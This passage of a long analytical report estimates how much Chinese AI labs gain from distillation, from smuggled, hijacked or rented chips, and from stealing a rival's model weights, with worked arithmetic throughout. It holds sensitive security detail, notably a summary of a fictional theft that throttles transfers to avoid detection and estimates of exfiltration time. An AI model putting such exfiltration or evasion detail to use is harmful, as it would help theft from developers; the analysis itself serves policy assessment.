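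Beijing rejected the whole advisory. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. The Foreign Ministry dismissed the advisory as unfounded accusations and smears, according to Stan (2026) in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Distillation is common, but that doesn't rebut the evidence about false accounts.

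### The dispute over size

CNAS argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to run such campaigns if they gained nothing. That is a good reason to think the data was worth the money and effort, but the firms may not have needed much of either. Lambert notes that paying a provider for outputs is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up. A firm with money but too few chips might do it for a modest gain.

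CNAS also suspects that Chinese developers depend on distillation because China has few companies that sell expert-made training data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues instead that such companies are easy to start and would appear if there were demand. On this view, cutting off distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories most, since large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

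The main technical disagreement is about what happens to the head start during reinforcement learning. CNAS thinks it compounds, because a student model that starts with better habits solves more of its practice problems and so learns from harder ones. Lambert thinks the head start accounts for a shrinking share of the final result as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, and doubts that using a rival's best model as a grader would add much or be affordable. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a June essay, likewise treats distilled data as an efficient starting point for reasoning but not the main driver of Chinese progress. Both effects could be real, and public evidence does not show which is larger.

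Anthropic takes a position between these, that distillation brings Chinese developers close to the American frontier but not level with it. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei said this is because distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, which lets these developers build much better models than their chips would ordinarily allow. The claim suits Anthropic's case for strict chip controls, since it explains why Chinese models remain close despite them.

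Epoch AI's view is similar but more tentative. It guesses that distillation can make a follower's compute go several times further. That would narrow but not close the gap in 2025, when Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. One of Epoch AI's reference points is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Other improvements contributed to that result, so Epoch AI treats it as an upper bound on the gain from distillation.

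Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. That gap fits Amodei's account, but it would also fit if distillation mattered little and Chinese researchers were good at their work. Toner considers several other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, at least as important as distillation. On the present evidence, distillation seems to speed up firms' progress, though by amounts that vary a good deal between them. The agencies have not shown that it is the core of these firms' work.

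### Separating distillation from the other causes

A simple model helps to keep the causes apart. Treat a follower's performance as the result of its effective compute, relative to the leader's:

effective compute = physical compute × own methods × copied methods × distillation

Suppose a firm has a tenth of the leader's compute but performs as well as the leader would with a third. Factors other than compute have then multiplied the firm's effective compute by about 3.3. If tests showed that distillation accounted for a factor of 2, the firm's researchers and the methods they learned from others would account for the remaining factor of about 1.7. These causes are not fully independent, since a skilled team will get more from the same data.

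| Possible cause | What would point to it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Gains in the skills the firm asked about, soon after it collected the replies | Providers' dated logs; the firm's training data |
| Its own researchers | New methods that other laboratories reproduce | Technical papers and replications |
| Published or copied methods | Similar gains at firms that did not distil | Publication dates; comparable firms |
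| Compute | Gains in line with the size of the training run | Chip counts, rental contracts, training records |
| A rival's model used as a research assistant | Faster engineering without the teacher's habits in the student | Logs that separate coding help from training data |

The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. No outside analyst can do this at full scale, CNAS explains, because the firm holds the starting model and its own data, the distilled outputs are scattered across several American providers, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are affordable and could show how the gain varies with the student model's size and the kind of data, but the results might not carry over to the largest models.

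An assessor can also compare skills within one firm. MiniMax's campaign concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, and Anthropic knows when it took place. If MiniMax's next model improved much more in those skills than in others, and a similar firm that did not distil showed no such pattern, distillation would be a likely cause:

estimated effect = (gain in targeted skills − gain in other skills) at the firm that distilled − the same difference at the comparison firm

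This estimate would be too high if MiniMax had also put more of its own staff and chips into coding. CNAS sees the same difficulty in comparing countries. Chinese models come closer to American ones in software engineering than in abstract puzzles, which could reflect distillation or a decision to work on what customers pay for. The assessor would need MiniMax's internal budgets to separate the effect of distillation from that of its own investment, and should use fresh test questions, because distilled models may do better on familiar benchmarks than on new problems.

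A student model's habits are weaker evidence. Some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's outputs. They could also have picked this up from Claude's replies on the public web, or from another Chinese model that had learned from Claude. Such answers can justify a closer look at the training data, but they don't show how much the student gained.

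## Counting smuggled, hijacked and covertly rented computing power

Chinese developers need less help from distillation if they have more chips than US export rules allow. The number of extra chips is hard to establish because smugglers hide their sales and cloud providers do not publish customer lists. Rough estimates suggest that smuggled chips are a small part of the world's compute but a large part of China's.

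### The lawful baseline

Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US rules and sold in China until April 2025, counts as only 0.15, although its fast memory makes it good at running models. The measure is therefore a better guide to training than to inference.

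At the end of 2025, five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad.

Newer figures, from October 2026, track chips by location rather than by owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

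A chip can be owned in one country, located in another and used from a third. If an American company owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chip counts as American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. Assessing what Chinese developers can do requires counting chips by use, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

### The Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations

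Two cases dominate the evidence on smuggling. In the larger, the US Justice Department indicted several employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, and arrested one of its executives. Prosecutors allege that the employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The front company allegedly had no room to store or use so many servers, and a network of brokers sent most of them on to China.

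The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, though other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. The charges had not been proved in court when Epoch AI published its analysis in April 2026.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 are suspected to have gone to China.

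A gap in an inventory doesn't show where the chips went. Some could have been in transit or storage, and Megaspeed could have sold others lawfully. In April 2026 the allegation rested on investigative reporting, not an indictment, so Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips had reached China. In September C4ADS said only that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. In November *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026) described the chips' destinations as undetermined but probably including China.

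Both cases supposedly follow the same pattern. A buyer in a country with looser rules places a plausible order, the manufacturer ships to that buyer, and someone else then takes control of the chips and moves them elsewhere. The manufacturer's sales records look normal, so investigators have to check whether the servers are still where the buyer said they would be.

### Epoch AI's two methods

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's compute and roughly a third of China's. Across the range, smuggled chips would make up between about a fifth and more than half of China's compute.

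One of Epoch AI's two methods starts with diversion, the point where chips leave lawful trade. Epoch AI listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 of these and the Megaspeed case for about 111,000, so almost nine-tenths of the total depends on two unproven cases.

Epoch AI then reduces the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and increases it for smuggling that nobody has detected:

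smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is accurate and reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. Suppose that three-quarters of the alleged Super Micro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, along with all the chips in the smaller cases. That makes about 191,000 H100-equivalents, or 153,000 after subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reports. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. At a detection rate of 10 percent it is 1.5 million, and at 80 percent it is 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives similar results for this method, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

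The detection rate is thus the most important number in the estimate. Epoch AI chose a median of 25 percent partly by analogy with tax evasion, where authorities detect about a quarter of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third. It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can also uncover that person's earlier deals. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

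The other method starts with resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal and traders advertise them fairly openly. Reporters for *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Many handled dozens of chips a month, and one described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells, and adds chips that end users import for themselves.

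For 2024, the estimate assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, or about 118,000 chips in total. If 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, the total rises to about 144,000. Over both years, the median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

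Epoch AI averages the two results, which partly explains why its final range is narrower than the range from either method. But the methods are not fully independent. Some of the Super Micro servers that the *Financial Times* found on sale in China in 2025 may be the same ones that appear in the indictment, so it is prudent to treat the true uncertainty as somewhat wider than the published range.

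### Why other estimates differ

| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Compute smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Compute smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The figures are closer than they look. CNAS counted chips only for 2024, and Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000 chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added its own simulation for 2025 to the CNAS figure. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that B200s and similar chips, each of which counts as more than two H100s, made up about half of what smugglers moved in 2025.

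Agreement between the three estimates gives them only limited support, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale method on CNAS's work. New evidence can also change the estimates substantially. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria reports that news of the Super Micro case alone raised his median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Customs records offer a more independent check. In September 2026, Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because the exporter has a reason to hide the shipment, while the Chinese importer is breaking no Chinese law and has much less reason to hide it.

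If all of the missing $3.2 billion went on AI servers at prices like those in the known cases, it would have bought roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate, from a single route. The true figure could be lower because the gap may include ordinary servers and black-market mark-ups, and goods that travel through a third country can also create a gap without any smuggling.

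The newest figures are much larger. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026 alone in *No Red Flags*. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. At the Super Micro price, that would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates for all earlier years combined.

The best evidence in the trade data is the price of servers entering China from Malaysia and Indonesia, which averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. China also records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records in exports to China, but this gap is less informative. China lists goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so a server that lawfully passed through another country would also add to the gap.

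Nanos and colleagues also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that would be around 1.1 million chips. The estimate falls within Epoch AI's range for 2025, but it is partly based on private sources that outsiders cannot check.

### China's total, from supply and from demand

Zakaria also estimated all the compute available to Chinese companies. The estimate includes about 460,000 H100-equivalents in lawfully bought foreign chips, 452,000 in smuggled chips, 904,000 in Chinese-made chips and 1,026,000 in compute rented abroad. The total is about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. On these figures, Chinese companies could use about 14 percent of the world's compute while lawfully owning far less.

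His colleague Nick Corvino worked from the other end for ChinaTalk, by asking how much compute China's AI services need. He estimated that answering users' requests keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy at any moment. If chips in service are busy 55 percent of the time, that takes about 431,000 of them, and training takes another 128,000. He then assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has ever bought are working at a given moment, since many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation:

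558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The close match with Zakaria's total is weak confirmation. Corvino's answer would have been 3.7 million at 15 percent and 2.2 million at 25 percent. His total also covers chips that China has bought, while Zakaria's includes rented compute and falls to about 1.8 million without it. Corvino warns that both totals could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents if the official meant 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.6 million if he meant 16-bit. The 16-bit number is close to Zakaria's figure excluding rented compute.

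### Compute rented from abroad

Renting needs a separate count because much of it has been lawful. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could use them through a cloud provider, subject to sanctions lists and limits on military and similar uses. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips have about as much computing power as 37,500 H100s, which is more than was involved in most of the smuggling cases on Epoch AI's list. Rental becomes covert when a customer uses a front company or a reseller to hide who is using the chips.

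King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set wide bounds on the total. For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not run clouds, which left about 16 million, and then what American frontier developers use, which left about 11 million. After further adjustments, about 9 million were available for anyone to rent. That is the most Chinese customers could have rented, and King does not suggest that they rented close to that much.

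Her lower bound of 670,000 comes from reported deals, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. Even the lower bound would raise China's compute by more than 60 percent. Zakaria's estimate of about a million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, relies on guesses about the size of particular sites, especially a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and on a multiplier for unreported deals.

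Cloud providers could narrow these ranges by disclosing how much computing power they rent to companies with Chinese parents. Zakaria asked the four largest American providers, and none would say. King knows of no provider that gives the figure to the US government either. Smaller providers are even less transparent, and a provider may not know who a reseller's customers are.

The law changed after these estimates were made. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Some rentals that were lawful in May might therefore now need a licence. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their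 Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans to such projects. Estimates from early 2026 could overstate how much computing power Chinese firms will be able to rent in 2027.

### Hijacked accounts and stolen keys

Criminals can also use compute at someone else's expense by taking over a company's cloud account or stealing an access key, a long password that lets a program send requests to a model. The key's owner pays for those requests. The Fireworks AI intruders apparently wanted mainly to resell access to models.

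Nobody seems to have published a total for hijacked AI compute comparable to the smuggling estimates. The usual measure is the victim's bill. In 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig investigated thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to access language models. It calculated that one such theft could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day if the thieves used the account to its limit. This was a worst-case estimate, not a reported loss.

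At $2 per chip-hour, $46,000 would rent about 960 H100s for a day. The thieves would have controlled less computing power than that, because the price of a model's answers includes the provider's profit and other costs. They also could not have trained their own model on those chips, since this kind of access key only lets its holder query a model that the provider runs. The answers could still be useful for distillation.

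An intruder with full control of a cloud account could train a model, but would have to stay hidden throughout. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take more than 15 months on 960 H100s. Most victims would see the bill long before then, and the provider can cut off the account as soon as someone notices. Hijacked compute is enough to run models, generate data or fine-tune a small model, but it isn't large or steady enough to train a frontier model.

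### Enough to train a frontier model?

Smuggled chips could support frontier training if enough of them reached the same owner. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about five times the 128,000 that Corvino estimates China devotes to training. But a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data at high speed, and many of the sellers in the press reports dealt in dozens or hundreds. Batches of that size are better suited to running models.

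Large diversions are more worrying. If the Super Micro allegations are true, brokers were moving thousands of complete servers, and a few buyers could have built big clusters from them. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, near the top of what developers attempted in 2025, would take 100,000 H100-equivalents nearly eight months. One buyer would need about 15 percent of the total in Epoch AI's median estimate. No public evidence shows such a concentration, and Zakaria notes that Nvidia would not service a smuggled cluster if it broke down.

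Rented compute is often steadier. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity on contracts of five to seven years, and that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres there to train their latest language models. The delay in sending data to and from China does not seem to matter much for large-scale training, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another and the engineers can be far away. Zakaria doubted that remote chips would be much use for such training because of this delay, but one of his readers disagreed.

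Tencent's 15,000 B200s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in under two weeks, but a run of 5 × 10²⁶ would take about 20 months. A single contract of that size is therefore enough to train a capable model, but not the largest ones. Several contracts at one site could be enough for the largest models if governments and providers let them continue.

All of these amounts also shrink quickly relative to the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new global computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. That is three times Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Smugglers would have to multiply their shipments by about two and a half each year to keep their share of the world's new compute.

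## Calculating what a thief can do with a stolen model

Suppose a developer about six months behind the frontier steals the weights of a rival's unreleased model and has 66,000 chips to run it on. The number of copies the developer could run, and roughly how long its advantage would last, can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but the answers depend heavily on the inputs, several of which are guesses.

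| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 3 trillion parameters (weights) | Invented; Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion |
| Storage | 1 byte per parameter | 8-bit numbers, a common format for running models |
| Chips (C) | 66,000 | A tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate of H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 |
| Peak speed per chip (F) | 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | An H100 in 8-bit arithmetic |
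| Share of peak achieved (u) | 0.1 | Guess |
| Active parameters (N) | 10¹¹ | Guess |
| Output per copy (r) | 50 tokens per second | Guess; about ten times as fast as most people read |

### Moving and loading the file

At one byte per parameter, the file is 3 terabytes, or 24 trillion bits. Sending it out of the owner's network at 1 gigabit per second would take about 6.7 hours. A hardware limit of 10 megabits per second would extend that to about four weeks, giving the owner much more time to notice.

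*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes the theft of a file of the same size. In the story, Chinese spies use an insider's administrator credentials to extract the keys that protect the weights. They take about 4 percent of the file from each of 25 servers, keeping each transfer below 1 gigabyte per second to avoid a spike in traffic. The active part takes under two hours. The owner's monitoring system detects an odd transfer, but too late to stop the theft.

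A thief can store a 3,000-gigabyte model on an ordinary disk, but running it requires loading it into the chips' own fast memory. With 80 gigabytes per chip, that takes at least 38 chips (3,000 ÷ 80 = 37.5).

### How many copies can work at once

One loaded set of weights can serve many sessions at the same time, so a "copy" here means one session working on its own task, not another 3-terabyte file. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and these are the active parameters. Each one requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A copy that produces r tokens per second therefore needs 2 × N × r operations per second, and the chips together deliver C × F × u:

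copies = C × F × u ÷ (2 × N × r)

With the assumed values, this is 1.32 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹³, or about 1.3 million copies. That is 20 per chip.

The number of copies is proportional to C and u, and inversely proportional to N. It falls to 132,000 if the thief achieves only 1 percent of peak speed or if the model has 10¹² active parameters, and to 13,200 if both are true. With 30 percent of peak speed and 3 × 10¹⁰ active parameters, it rises to 13 million. Running each copy more slowly allows more copies, but their total output stays at 66 million tokens per second.

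The formula leaves out memory. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, stores what it has already read so that it does not have to reprocess it at every step. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents mostly reread this stored material and that this is adding to a shortage of memory chips.

Suppose each copy's store takes 5 gigabytes, and the thief loads the model onto groups of 64 chips. Each group has 5,120 gigabytes of memory, of which the weights take 3,000. The rest has room for 424 copies. The lower of the two limits is the one that counts:

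| Thief | Chips | Copies, limited by speed | Copies, limited by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group that can only just load the model | 38 | 760 | 8 |
| Criminals with $46,000 a day of rented chips | 960 | 19,200 | 6,360 |
| The developer in the example | 66,000 | 1.3 million | 437,000 |
| One owner of all the chips in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | 660,000 | 13 million | 4.4 million |

The memory limit constrains a small group of chips most, because the weights fill nearly all of the group's memory. Eight copies of the model could still work day and night on one problem.

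### Checking the formula against real chips

A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded coding sessions to measure how many agents a system can serve at once. According to Nvidia, the system must meet targets for output speed and for the wait before the first token. The published results use DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, about half as many as the stolen model.

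Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that Nvidia's recent GB300 ran 57.5 agents per chip, while the older H200, which has about the same peak speed as an H100, ran 1.4.

At that rate, 66,000 H200s could run about 92,000 agents, a fourteenth of what the formula gives. If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, as the B200 does, the same nominal compute would come from 26,400 GB300s, which could run 1.5 million agents. The formula is therefore about right for the newest chips but gives far too many agents for older ones.

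Memory and the links between chips explain much of the difference. Li (2026) argues in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that comparisons of chips for inference should include both. The GB300 system in the test joins 72 chips with very fast links, and a thief who buys loose chips from several smugglers would not have those links. But a thief who runs research jobs overnight could accept slower agents than a paying customer would, and so fit more of them on an old chip.

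The stolen model may also need more hardware to run than DeepSeek's. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the AI chips the world can make from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the number at 33 to 171 million with frontier models. These figures imply that a frontier agent needs 11 to 58 times as much hardware, but part of that gap may reflect prices, because the frontier estimate relies partly on what an hour of an agent's work costs.

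If the stolen model is equally demanding, the 26,400 GB300s could run between 26,000 and 137,000 agents, while the 66,000 H200s could run only 1,600 to 8,300. An assessor who knows how many chips a thief has but not their type could easily misjudge the number of agents by a factor of ten.

A copy of a model is also not equivalent to a worker. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

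### Ord's argument about costly inference

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that stolen weights could lose much of their value as models use more compute to answer. He starts from reports that ever larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains, while letting a model reason for longer was bringing large ones. He then considers what follows if training compute stays at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while inference compute grows a hundredfold.

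In that case the thief avoids only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold each year. It still has to pay for the inference, which would be most of the total cost at the scale of today's leading models. The same chips would also run only a hundredth as many copies.

Ord writes the compute that a model uses over its lifetime roughly as

total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

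where D is the number of training tokens, d the number of questions users ask and I the number of tokens per answer. A theft saves the first two terms but not the last.

How much that matters depends on how many chips the thief has. Suppose the stolen model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. At the assumed 10 percent of peak speed, 66,000 chips would need about 14 months to use that much compute on inference, and 660,000 chips would need about six weeks. For a thief with that many chips, the compute saved on training soon becomes small compared with the compute used to run the model. A thief with 960 chips would need 82 years, so it gets a model it could never have trained and uses little compute to run it compared with what training took.

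Ord accepts that the cost depends on use, and notes that a model answering a single question could generate trillions of tokens before the total cost changed much. His argument therefore applies most strongly to a thief who wants to serve millions of customers, and only weakly to one with a few important tasks, who can run the model for a long time on each. By his rule of thumb, a hundredfold increase in inference is about as useful as a 25-fold increase in pre-training, at least until longer reasoning stops helping.

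The premise that pre-training has levelled off looks doubtful in 2026. Bengio and colleagues found that more compute in initial training was still improving models, although longer reasoning had brought particularly large gains on complex problems. Ord himself said in February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, that he expected some further gains from pre-training, with an appreciable slowdown only from 2027. If newer weights contain more ability than GPT-4's did, they are also worth more to a thief.

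Developers can also use inference during training, which builds the benefits of that inference into the weights. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind trained to play the board game Go. It repeatedly searched many moves ahead, then trained its network to reproduce the results of those searches without searching. By the end of training, its rating was 5,185 with search, far above any human, and 3,055 without it, about the level of a human professional. Anyone who stole that network could have had a professional-level player with almost no compute.

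Falling prices count against Ord's picture of a lasting burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with him that hard new tasks can be expensive at first, but estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, an OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 and a later one needed 5 million that December. The cost fell only to about a third, because the later model was more expensive per token. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated an even faster fall since 2023, of about 13-fold a year.

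Cheaper inference helps a thief less than it helps everyone else. Better chips and serving software make the stolen model cheaper to run, but much of the fall in price comes from newer, smaller models that reach the same answer in fewer steps. If the price falls 13-fold a year, others could buy the stolen model's performance for less than a third of its original price after six months. The thief would then have little reason to keep running the stolen model. Ord's conclusion that stolen weights lose value quickly is therefore stronger than the reason he gives for it.

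### How long the lead lasts

One way to measure the gain is by the length of the tasks a model can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months. A developer six months behind therefore has a horizon shorter by a factor of

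2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2

If the leader's model can do tasks that take a person 24 hours, the follower's can do tasks of about seven and a half. The theft removes that difference on the first day, but the benefit then shrinks, because the follower's own models would have improved anyway. If its models keep improving at the same speed and the lag is L months, the benefit after t months is

gain = 2^((L − t) ÷ 3.6)

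With a six-month lag, the thief's gain is 3.2 at the start, 1.8 after three months and 1 after six, when the stolen model is no better than what the thief would have built. Spending three months getting the model to run well would therefore use up most of the gain. If the thief could have downloaded an open-weight model four months behind the frontier, the gain starts at only 2.2.

The estimate is fairly robust to changes in METR's method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which keeps the value of a six-month lag between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons were much less certain than the doubling time.

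A bigger doubt is whether such tests reflect ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. If horizons in real work double only every seven months, a six-month lag means a 1.8-fold difference in horizon instead of a 3.2-fold one.

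### A gain in level and a gain in rate

In the calculation so far, the theft gives the thief a one-time gain in capability, letting it do today what it would otherwise have done in six months. A stolen model that can do AI research may also increase how fast the thief improves its methods, and that gain accumulates for as long as the faster rate lasts.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its models to speed up its own research. The story measures the speedup with a multiplier, where 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. If China had stolen the early Agent-1, its research would have sped up by nearly 50 percent. But China's leaders expect the theft to be detected and may get only one chance, so they have to choose between stealing Agent-1 and waiting for a better model. In February 2027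 they steal Agent-2, which triples OpenBrain's research speed.

Let the gap be the number of months of ordinary research that separate the two sides' methods. Then

gap after t months = starting gap + (leader's multiplier − thief's multiplier) × t

Suppose the gap starts at six months, the leader works at three times the ordinary speed, and the thief gets no research help from its own models.

| What the thief does | Thief's multiplier | Gap after six months |
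|---|---|---|
| Steals nothing | 1 | 18 months |
| Steals the model but uses it only for other work | 1 | 18 months |
| Uses it for research, with too few chips for the full effect | 2 | 12 months |
| Uses it for research with the full effect | 3 | 6 months |

In the second case, the thief has the leader's model but is still falling behind as fast as before in its ability to build the next one. Even with the full effect, the thief only stops falling further behind. If the thief's own models also helped it, the theft would be worth less than the table suggests.

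A thief with few chips is unlikely to get the full effect, because research needs experiments as well as ideas. In the *Compute Forecast* behind the scenario, the leading company uses only 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run its AI researchers and 35 percent for their experiments. If the thief divided its 66,000 chips in the same way, about 5,000 would run copies of the model. By the formula, those chips could still run 100,000 copies, but the copies would have to share about 23,000 chips for experiments.

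Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if experiments are the bottleneck and the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best people, the laboratory should run no AI researchers at all, because each one takes chips away from experiments. *AI 2027* also allows for bottlenecks. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its next model, Agent-3. Together they equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but OpenBrain's research goes only four times as fast.

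Newer evidence suggests that the speed-up is real but smaller than in the account so far. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's judgement that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that several of them also wrote. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

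With a multiplier of 1.7, a follower that starts six months behind and steals nothing would be about ten months behind after half a year. If it stole the model and got the full effect, it would still be six months behind, so the theft would save it about four months of research. The saving would be smaller for a released model that the follower could already use through a reseller.

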